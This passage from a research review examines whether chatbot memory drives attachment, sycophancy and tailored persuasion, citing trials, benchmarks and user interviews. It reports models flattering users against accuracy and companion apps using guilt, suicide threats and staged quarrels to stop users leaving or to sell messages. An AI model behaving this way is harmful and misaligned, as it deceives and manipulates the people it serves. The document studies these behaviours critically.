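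A companion app had weaker effects in another trial. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after the first and second weeks, but not after the third.

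People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more. That correlation can't show which came first, but it fits a theory that people see a chatbot as humanlike largely because they need connection. People who most wanted company on the first day later saw the chatbot as the most humanlike. If that theory is right, a lonely person might attribute a mind to a chatbot whether or not it remembers them.

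Guingrich and Graziano point out that in most earlier trials of this length, every group used a chatbot. One was a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which varied voice and topic but not memory. The people who used the chatbot most tended to report more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

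A chatbot without memory could therefore still become part of someone's day. Limiting the length or frequency of conversations would address repeated use more directly. But no trial has shown that such a limit reduces attachment either, and users who rely on the chatbot for help would immediately get less of it.

### People and conditions the trials left out

Both large trials recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Neither trial included minors, so the predictions about teenagers remain untested.

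The participants also had little time to become attached. Their conversations totaled 100 to 200 minutes in Kirk and colleagues' trial and at most 100 minutes in Akbulut and colleagues'. Participants knew the trial would end on a fixed date and had agreed to let researchers study what they said. They returned to the chatbot partly because they were paid, whereas people open companion apps because they want to talk.

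Assigned topics limited what the chatbot could remember. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, half the participants debated policy, and having a chatbot remember their views on taxation is unlikely to make people feel cared for. The other half chose from a list of emotional topics and might never have mentioned what worried them most. In ordinary use, a chatbot's memories accumulate around whatever matters most to the user, which may be what makes those memories influential.

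The averages could also hide large effects on a small number of people. If memory raised separation distress by 20 points in one person in 20 and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by one point, which even the larger trial would probably not detect. Before that trial began, 4% of its participants, or about 80 people, used AI every day for companionship or emotional support. Critics worry most about these users, but roughly 40 in each memory condition is far too few to detect a modest effect among them.

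Memory may also have been less effective in these trials than it is in current products. Llama 3.1 was far smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial, and its memory consisted of summaries. Akbulut and colleagues told their chatbot to use what participants had said but not to speculate beyond that. Products that search years of chats and make inferences about a user could have stronger effects, though wrong inferences could also put people off.

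The trials suggest that, for most adults, a few weeks of short conversations with a chatbot that remembers them are unlikely to produce a much stronger bond than the same conversations with one that forgets. They don't show that memory never matters, but they aren't evidence that it creates attachment either. To find out whether it does in heavy users, researchers could adapt the suggested trial with talking toys to adults who already talk to an AI companion every day.

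The trials provide even less evidence about influence. A stored profile might make a chatbot more agreeable, as MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports, without making users feel closer to it. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those conversations could show whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive, but the researchers left the results for a separate paper.

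## Whether memory makes AI more flattering or persuasive

A chatbot can influence someone who feels no attachment to it, and memory could add to that influence through sycophancy or tailored persuasion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a memory profile records that the girl thinks Maya treats her badly, the model may take the girl's side more readily. Tailored persuasion uses what the model knows about her, such as her dread of being left out, to choose the argument most likely to persuade her. Unlike sycophancy, which pushes people further in the direction they already lean, tailored persuasion can push them in any direction a company or an advertiser wants.

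### Agreement and the user's own history

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's chat history in the context window. They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

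The researchers used "agreement sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement or flattery. Another model judged the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Its judgments matched the majority of three human raters about four times in five.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
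|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

When given a profile, Gemini found no fault with the user in roughly three-quarters of the cases where the forum had. But the profile only condensed the same conversations, so it contained less about the student than the transcripts did. Jain and colleagues suspect the effect came from the accompanying instructions to personalise replies. If they are right, a company could reduce the effect by rewriting those instructions, without deleting anything.

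The rise in agreement also had little to do with information about the user. It did not depend on how accurately a model could describe the student's personality. When the researchers filled the context window with synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini.

The study does not establish why. A model given a long record of an assistant doing as it is asked may continue the pattern. Long inputs may also degrade some models' output, since Llama produced gibberish with more than half of the synthetic contexts, which the researchers had to exclude. Under either explanation, a chatbot that forgets between conversations could still become more agreeable during a long one.

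Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, in which a model frames information to fit the user's outlook. Each student read pairs of short explanations of a government policy, one written with their conversation history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their own politics. History made no significant difference on average. But the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's position when the student had rated the model's guess about their political views as very accurate.

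A model can slant an explanation towards someone's politics only if it can infer those politics, and two weeks of questions about statistics and recipes may not reveal them. Selective forgetting could work well here, because removing the political clues should remove the slant. The researchers tested only two models and used full conversations, so their results do not show whether a memory profile has the same effect.

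### Memories treated as evidence

Sycophancy usually starts with an opinion in the user's current message. With memory, an old opinion can affect the answers to neutral questions in every later conversation. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user once told the system they had learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. When the researchers put one such mistaken memory before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

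*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found even higher rates. The researchers gave 18 models a list of memories followed by a question that called for an objective answer, and the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in 97% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 59%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 100%. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories. But they used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic, so everyday rates are probably much lower.

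The choice of memories may also explain why GPT-5.2 did badly here when its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had resisted the students' profiles. A student's profile was rarely relevant to the conflict, whereas these researchers chose memories that pointed to a particular answer.

The way a system records its memories also affects how often it adopts a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception and later asked a related question. They counted how often a model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, but 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time with three commercial memory systems that extract short notes from a conversation. On science questions, the rate rose much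 less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the sycophancy on memory extraction, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0, the worst system, was almost equally sycophantic whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or challenged it, but its sycophancy rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation also reduced sycophancy, as did storing a summary.

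These results suggest that remembering more can be safer than remembering a little. Gradual compression could make a chatbot more sycophantic if it reduced a long discussion of the quarrel to "feels that Maya is unfair to her" and left out the assistant's suggestion of another explanation. Deleting everything would avoid that error but also remove useful corrections. In moral dilemmas where the stored belief was right and the model had at first been wrong, memory led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time.

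It is hard to filter out the memories that cause sycophancy without losing the helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose wording was sufficiently similar to the question. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories properly from 20% to 97%. Having another model select the relevant memories preserved most of the benefit of memory but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This is unsurprising, because a mistaken belief about the Great Wall is highly relevant to a question on that subject and would be selected.

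### What flattering advice does to people

Tests of models don't show whether people act on the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that would disagree. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

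The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a dilemma. A warm, humanlike style did not significantly change them, so changing a chatbot's manner may weaken attachment without making its advice more balanced. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests one way the harm occurs. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things. For the girl, that would mean an answer that addresses her hurt feelings but not why Maya might be upset.

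All of this happened within a single conversation, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. In the main study, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with other people.

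The researchers reset these chatbots' history after each conversation, so the chatbots had no memory of earlier ones. Users of both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot still felt slightly better understood over the weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they suggest that a chatbot could still compete with its users' friends even if a company removed its memory.

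Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, yet the conversation moved choices away from those leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. The AI apparently flattered people but also told them things they had not considered. A more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit, though it did not push people significantly further apart than having no conversation.

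The two sets of findings are compatible, because sycophantic advice can be worse than frank advice but better than no advice. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared it with no advice. The subject probably matters too, since a person choosing investments wants to get the answer right, and a person describing a quarrel may mostly want support. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles on personal topics, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

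No experiment has yet used memory to make a chatbot more sycophantic and then measured the effect on people, but multiplying existing results gives a rough estimate. If a memory profile raises the share of uncritical replies by 45 percentage points, as it did for Gemini, and going from 0% to 100% uncritical replies lowers willingness to repair a relationship by 10%, then memory would lower that willingness by about 0.45 × 10%, or 4.5%, in one conversation. For a model like GPT 5.1, whose replies did not change significantly, the expected effect would be close to zero. In the DeepMind trial, memory only slightly increased the number of suggestions people accepted, which also suggests a modest effect.

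### Arguments tailored to the person

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's opinions, while persuasion means trying to change them. The strongest evidence that personal information helps an AI persuade people comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Its 900 participants each debated a political or social question for ten minutes, on a side the researchers assigned, against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of these opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's side were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with those facts than against a person without them.

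That widely quoted figure combines GPT-4's skill with the value of the information. Without the six facts, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9% higher than a human's, although this difference was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This increase is the result most relevant to memory, and it was only just significant (p = 0.04). Human opponents did not detectably benefit from having the same facts.

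Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested written messages on 1,788 people. In one study, the model behind ChatGPT wrote iPhone advertisements for people with particular personality traits, such as being outgoing or reserved. Outgoing participants tended to prefer the advertisement written for outgoing people. The same was true of two other traits, but not of agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements made no significant difference. However, the study compares a message that fits the reader with one written for the opposite personality, which may exaggerate the advantage of tailoring over a good general advertisement. It also measures how effective people think a message is, and they may rate a message highly without changing their minds.

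*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit from personalisation in a far larger study. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Personalisation increased the AI's persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Instructing the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Further training to select persuasive replies added 2.32 points for openly available models. Where these methods made the AI more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

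| Study | Personal information | What participants did | Benefit of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | A trait or value named in the prompt | Mostly compared or rated messages | Preferred matching messages for most traits tested |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six survey answers | Debated an assigned side | 49% higher odds of moving towards the AI's side |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Their opinion and reasons for it; in some versions, nine demographic and political facts | Discussed an issue for about nine minutes | 0.43 percentage points |

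The last study's estimate is more precise because it was larger than Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which had only about 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. The two studies' results may also differ because of how much the AI could learn from the conversation itself. People in an open conversation state their objections, so giving the AI a written version beforehand adds little. Salvi and colleagues' participants were defending a position they might not hold, so their arguments revealed less about them, and background facts could have been more useful.

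The broader evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that tailoring political messages to demographic details did not make them more persuasive, but they warn against concluding that personalisation cannot work. They expect an advantage to appear with more capable models or different methods.

### Persuasion over many conversations

None of these experiments tested memory accumulated over many conversations. Six survey answers are similar to data an advertiser could buy, and even a participant's written reasons cover only one opinion on one day. After months, an AI's memory could include what the girl regrets, whom she envies and which arguments have worked on her before. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one reviewed study that explicitly used personalisation, and most of the studies tested people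 just once. The small benefit Hackenburg and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence about products with long memories.

Such memories are already technically possible. *MERIT* (2026) describes a prototype for selling insurance across repeated conversations. It summarizes each conversation and records which strategies worked and what concessions were made in negotiation. It also keeps estimates of the customer's trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide. The prototype shows how a persuader could use memory, but not how much real customers would lose as a result.

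Selective forgetting might miss inferences the system makes, like Target's pregnancy predictions. A filter on emotional disclosures would still leave a note that someone gives in when an offer is about to expire. A rule to prevent this kind of manipulation would have to cover such notes or ban all use of memory for sales.

### Influence that survives forgetting

Forgetting should work best against errors that begin with a stored belief. If the system has deleted its note that the girl thinks Maya is unfair, the note cannot affect Thursday's answer. But the protection ends as soon as she repeats her complaint. The models that Jain and colleagues tested also excused the user in 30% to 73% of cases with no history. Training models to disagree when they should would help in those cases too, and users could keep the memories the system has stored.

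Designed forgetting would also fail to prevent influence that depends on a company's aims. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% of those who saw the sponsored books in search results. Choosing at random would have given 20%. A companion app also needs only the current conversation to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A model can learn a good deal about someone's character as they talk. Jain and colleagues cite research in which models inferred personality traits from conversations of just 15 turns.

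Limiting what a company stores may do more to curb tailored persuasion than limiting what its AI can recall. A company that keeps transcripts can still search them for a user's weaknesses and use what it finds to decide which offer to show and when. Deleting the transcripts would prevent this, unless the company had already saved its conclusions.

None of these experiments studied minors. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 38 on average, and the youngest people whose conversations Jain and colleagues used were college students. Yet Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. A chatbot that always takes their side might sway teenagers more than adults, because teenagers care so much about acceptance, or teenagers might be quicker to notice flattery from a machine. Researchers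 could find out by comparing an ordinary chatbot with one trained to present the other person's point of view, each with and without memory. This would not give any teenager worse advice than current products do.

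## What users of companion apps report

Outside the trials, many users of companion apps already care about their chatbot. Their posts, interviews and chat logs show what attachment looks like in everyday life and how people react when a companion forgets them. They are much weaker evidence of whether memory caused the attachment, because none of the researchers compared similar users whose chatbots did and did not have memory.

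### Teenagers' posts on Reddit

For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities where people discuss AI. They used keywords to find posts about attachment, overuse or distress. A language model then selected posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of teachers or parental rules. The model also extracted 17,053 relevant quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and settled on 53 topics.

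Nobody checked the posters' real ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have given that label. More than half of the quotations came from one forum for Character.AI users.

The keywords also skewed the collection towards unhappy users. They included "can't live without" and "lost my chats", and posts scored extra points for combining attachment with distress. The collection therefore shows what kinds of problems users can have, but not how common they are. A teenager who enjoys a companion app for half an hour a week has little reason to post about it, and the filter would probably have dropped such a post.

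Many of the posters had turned to a chatbot because it was available when parents were busy or friends didn't know what to say. One said that practising romantic conversations with an AI had given them the confidence to tell a boy they liked him. Another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people to use a chatbot almost every day. A third knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if this would hurt it.

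### Three sources of felt reciprocity

Namvarpour and colleagues explain reactions like this guilt through perceived reciprocity, the user's sense that the companion is responding to them as a lasting social partner. They suggest that this sense has three sources: replies that address what the user has just said, a shared past that makes today's conversation feel like part of a longer relationship, and a stable, recognisable name, voice and personality that make the user feel someone is there.

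Designed forgetting removes only part of one of the three sources, the shared past, because the user still remembers earlier conversations. The researchers did not measure how much each source contributes, and they offer the three as a way to study these relationships rather than as proof of what causes attachment.

Availability may matter more to these teenagers than memory, judging by the number of posts on each subject. Topics about AI as an always-available source of comfort covered 1,553 posts. Memory failures were one of ten topics, including complaints about updates and censorship, that together covered 584 posts. But these counts may understate the importance of memory, because people tend to notice it only when it fails.

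Memory may also help users see the companion as a distinct individual. *How AI Companionship Develops* surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Those who attributed more agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) to their companion had a stronger parasocial experience with it, even after the researchers accounted for how humanlike or intelligent it seemed. Memory is only one of seven capacities in their definition of agency, so the result does not isolate the effect of memory.

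The same researchers then had 110 of these users chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot that received the text of their earlier sessions. From the third week, participants' views of this chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companions. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new one, which suggests that users bring part of the relationship with them. Everyone's chatbot had memory, so the change could have come from memory or from repeated use. The two large trials that switched memory on and off make repeated use the more likely explanation.

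### Users who remember for the companion

Several of the teenagers' posts describe the effort of keeping a forgetful companion consistent. One poster repeatedly reminded a character of things it kept forgetting. Others wrote biographies, saved prompts, or copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Namvarpour and colleagues call this emotional labour.

A teenager could get around designed forgetting in the same way, by pasting a summary of the past month into each new chat. Only a determined user would bother, so forgetting might still protect someone who opened the app out of boredom. But it would be least effective for the most attached users, who are critics' main concern. The effort of rebuilding a companion's past might even deepen the bond, though nobody has tested this.

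Remembering facts about the user was only part of what made a companion feel like the same companion. One poster wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Another could have recreated a character on a different service but did not expect it to feel like the same companion. These posts suggest that a company could keep every stored memory and still break the bond by changing the model.

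The researchers recommend letting users decide what a companion remembers, including whether sensitive disclosures should be temporary. They do not propose forgetting by default. They also warn that giving users more ownership of a companion's memories might intensify attachment or make a loss feel more personal.

### Signs of dependence in chat logs

Chat logs are a better guide than Reddit posts to how often dependence appears in ordinary use. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated after the survey of 303 people. They left out histories that were only role-play, because a character's despair is weak evidence of how the person writing it feels.

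The researchers looked separately for overreliance and harm. They defined overreliance as turning to the AI for emotional support in a way that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgement. At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the histories but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm within or through the relationship appeared in 10.5% of the histories (about 12 of 114).

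The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a single message was enough for a history to count. But the logs may understate what happens to committed users. Among donors whose chats had usable dates, the median history covered only about two and a half hours, so few of them had time to build the shared past that memory is supposed to create. Harm away from the app may also never appear in a chat.

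Nguyen and colleagues also cite research that associates using chatbots for companionship with lower wellbeing among regular users. The companionship could lower wellbeing, or unhappy people could be more likely to seek it. The role of disclosure is also hard to interpret. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, users who were more engaged in their conversations reported more attachment and psychological dependence, even after the researchers accounted for how much users disclosed. Of these measures, only engagement consistently predicted both outcomes. If disclosure were the main route to attachment, as social penetration theory suggests, it should have been a more consistent predictor.

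### Companions that resist being left

Some companions pressure users to stay. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat extracts. One woman's companion said it would kill itself if she left. Another companion kept asking whether its user really loved it, however often she said yes. A third picked fights and "blocked" its user, who then used up her free daily messages trying to win it back and had to pay for more.

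Chen and Hiniker call these relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The researchers recruited some participants from among people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. The interviews are good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but not of how often.

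*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o posed as the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies used tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or curiosity (offering to show the user a selfie) to prolong the conversation.

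The researchers then tested the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment, so some people apparently stayed to object. The tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

The most engaged users are probably the most exposed to manipulative replies to farewells, because they are more likely to say goodbye. Only 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, contained a farewell, but across the datasets the share rose above half in the longest conversations. If apps responded manipulatively to 37% of farewells, whatever the conversation's length, this would happen in about 4% of conversations overall (0.115 × 0.37) and in more than 18% of the longest. These estimates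 are rough because the farewell and manipulation rates come from different sets of conversations.

Most of the pressure tactics do not depend on memory of earlier conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found such tactics after only four exchanges, and most of the behaviour that Chen and Hiniker describe needs little more than the current conversation.

| What the companion did | Does it need cross-session memory? |
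|---|---|
| Used guilt or curiosity to delay a goodbye | No |
| Threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up | No |
| Ended every turn with another question | No |
| Picked quarrels that used up free messages | No |
| Told a user who came back after years that it had missed her | No; the date of her last visit is enough |
| Sent jealous messages while the user was visiting her boyfriend | Yes, unless she had mentioned him in the same thread |
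| Prepared surprises for a birthday and an anniversary | Yes |
| Brought up a small detail from days earlier | Yes |

The most coercive tactics need no memory, while two of the three that do need it are affectionate. Forgetting would therefore prevent the birthday surprise but not the suicide threat. However, affection can also make it harder for people to leave. The woman whose companion brought up small details said she felt he had genuinely remembered what she told him. Another said she found her companion more endearing the more it learned about her, until it became "more than a tool". She later had second thoughts about deleting the app when her companion responded emotionally to her farewell. Memory may have made that response harder to resist, although the response itself did not require any.

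Memory could also make coercion more precise. Suppose the girl who quarrelled with Maya said goodbye to her companion, and it replied that it now knew how she had felt when Maya ignored her. A rule against manipulative farewells would cover both that reply and a general plea to stay.

### When a chatbot forgets something personal

Forgetting can hurt users too. For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users about times when a chatbot had forgotten something they told it. Eight used ChatGPT and four used Character.AI. Seven had started with practical tasks such as homework, and only two had started because they wanted company.

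Ten of the twelve participants said they felt annoyed or frustrated when the chatbot forgot something. Six had stronger reactions if the forgotten information was personal, and used words such as "hurt", "disappointed" and "sad". One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another said it felt as if the chatbot was not listening. One participant felt only a slight disappointment that lasted "maybe a millisecond".

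Believing that the chatbot was only a machine did not always prevent these feelings. Danisan argues that confiding in something leads people to expect recognition, whatever they believe about it. The same user could be unbothered when the chatbot forgot a painting tip but mind when it forgot a diet plan. This fits the diary study by Ray and colleagues, in which students took being forgotten as a sign that they mattered less to the other person.

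After such failures, three participants confided less, while two said they stayed as open as before or became more so. One of the three described the errors as a "reality check" that the chatbot did not know everything about them. An advocate of designed forgetting might welcome that reaction. But most participants carried on, correcting the chatbot or repeating what it had lost. One, who had spent at least 30 hours talking to a single character and called it "a huge crutch", compared their conversations to talking with a person who has dementia. People who had given up on chatbots were unlikely to volunteer for the interviews, so forgetting may drive away more users than these accounts suggest.

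Unlike designed forgetting, these failures came with no warning of what the chatbots would lose. Some chatbots forgot a story's setting partway through a conversation, probably because it had outgrown the context window. Others contradicted what users had told them, for example by advising an introvert as if they loved going out. One participant had expected the chatbot to remember like a person and wished they had known its limits from the start. A chatbot that openly kept nothing from one day to the next might disappoint people less than one that remembered unreliably.

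### Grief for a changed companion

Some users describe the loss of a companion as a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts from five Reddit communities about chatbots and AI relationships. In a random sample of 500 posts, 10% discussed an ending or a serious disruption. The researchers then used a language model to find more such posts and read about 800 of them, stopping when they found no new patterns.

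People reacted very differently to similar events. Those who gave their companion a name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner tended to write about heartbreak, while those who treated it as a tool complained of poor service and asked whether anyone else had the same problem. The grief may depend on how people already thought of the companion, but posts written after a loss can't show how people spoke about it before.

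Much of this grief followed a change in how companions behaved, or the loss of the companions themselves, rather than a loss of memory. The best-known case began in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play. According to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, users said their companions had become "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized", and some showed signs of depression and trauma. When the companion app Soulmate shut down later that year, some users held digital funerals. Jaime Banks, who studied their reactions, found that people wavered between seeing the closure as technology becoming outdated, as a break-up and as a literal death.

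A companion can seem to be gone even when it keeps its memories. One ChatGPT user, who had what they called an AI family on the older model GPT-4o, realised that the family would keep all its memories on GPT-5 but would not be "the same beings". For others, memory was central. One accused a company of wiping a companion's memories "of us and our bond".

A companion's memory loss hurts users partly because nobody else shared the relationship. When two friends fall out, both still remember what they did together, and mutual acquaintances may too. A user whose companion has been reset is the only one who remembers, and the companion sounds the same but no longer recognizes them. Other people may also find the user's grief ridiculous. Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply the psychologist Pauline Boss's idea of ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. The chatbot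 still answers, so users have no obvious moment to start mourning.

### Why some users try to restore a companion

The same ambiguity gives people a reason to keep trying to recover a companion. Many of the posters thought of the companion as separate from her software, so they reasoned that the real companion still existed after a company's update and that they could rescue her. They tried to transfer her "essence" to another service using chat logs, personality descriptions and saved memories.

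Some users could not stop trying to bring a lost companion back. One repeatedly loaded an archive of conversations and letters into a new chat, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. People who believed the loss was final, or who had ended the relationship themselves, were more likely to look back on it and move on. One user who had ended the relationship set firm rules, such as sending no last message and looking for no replacement character.

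These patterns suggest that a reset the user chooses will hurt less than one the company imposes, and that a clear ending will hurt less than a partial one. But people who choose to leave may already be less attached or have more support elsewhere, and few of the posts described such endings. People who recover quickly are also less likely to keep posting about their loss.

### Forgetting from the first day or after a bond exists

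These accounts of grief concern people who lost all or part of an existing relationship. They are strong evidence that a company can hurt attached users by taking away a companion's past, but weak evidence about users whose companions have never remembered anything, because those users have no remembered history to lose. An advocate of forgetting can accept these accounts and still argue that new users should start with companions that have no memory, so that fewer of them face such a loss.

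That argument assumes that people would bond less with a companion that has no memory, which the posts cannot confirm. If a warm manner and nightly use are enough to create attachment, users of such a companion would still grieve when the company changed the model or closed the app. Trials with adults have found that memory has little effect on closeness, but they were too short to test whether memory makes a later loss worse.

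A companion that deletes each memory after 30 days falls between the two cases. A new user has a month to get used to being remembered, and then the companion loses something every day. If the app explains this clearly at the start, users may treat it as part of what the companion is like. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose something similar for whole relationships, with a cloud-shaped companion that has a limited life from the outset. They have not tested whether this reduces grief, and people who agree to an ending at first may come to dread it weeks later.

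Users' reports of grief are a reason for caution about adding forgetting to companions people already use, even if it would have been better from the start. A teenager who has confided in a companion for a year could experience a new memory limit as a punishment, or as a friend suddenly losing interest. Some users described Character.AI's exclusion of minors from open-ended chat as "absolute hell", though that removed the whole companion, not just its memory.

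Warning users in advance and phasing in the change would at least make clear what was happening. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also recommend letting people keep a readable copy of their conversations, which could help them make sense of what they have lost. But users could also use that copy to rebuild the companion elsewhere, and the person caught in the cycle of reviving and losing a companion had kept such a copy.

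## What is lost when an AI cannot remember

Forgetting has drawbacks even if it weakens attachment. A patient may have to explain an illness again every week, and a chatbot may miss signs that someone is getting worse. How much is lost depends on what people use the AI for. Researchers have measured this loss best in health conversations, and much less well for pupils and disabled users.

### Health conversations

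CareCall is a voice chatbot that phones middle-aged and older people in South Korea who live alone, many of them on low incomes. It calls once a week for a two- or three-minute chat about things like meals, sleep and health. In most areas, local officials check the recordings and contact anyone who seems unwell. The first version, launched in November 2021, had no memory of earlier calls. In September 2022 the developers added a memory that summarises what people say about their health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visit. This let CareCall ask how someone's leg was feeling instead of only whether anything hurt.

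Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 66 people who used CareCall with memory and 81 who used it without. They analysed a total of 1,252 calls from users' first ten weeks. Calls averaged 88 seconds with memory and 75 without. People gave details about a health problem in 59.4% of calls with memory and 26.9% of calls without it, and described their treatment in detail in 31.8% and 13.5%, respectively. These details could help an official decide whom to visit. For example, when CareCall followed up on one man's insomnia, he revealed that he had taken sleeping pills for over 30 years.

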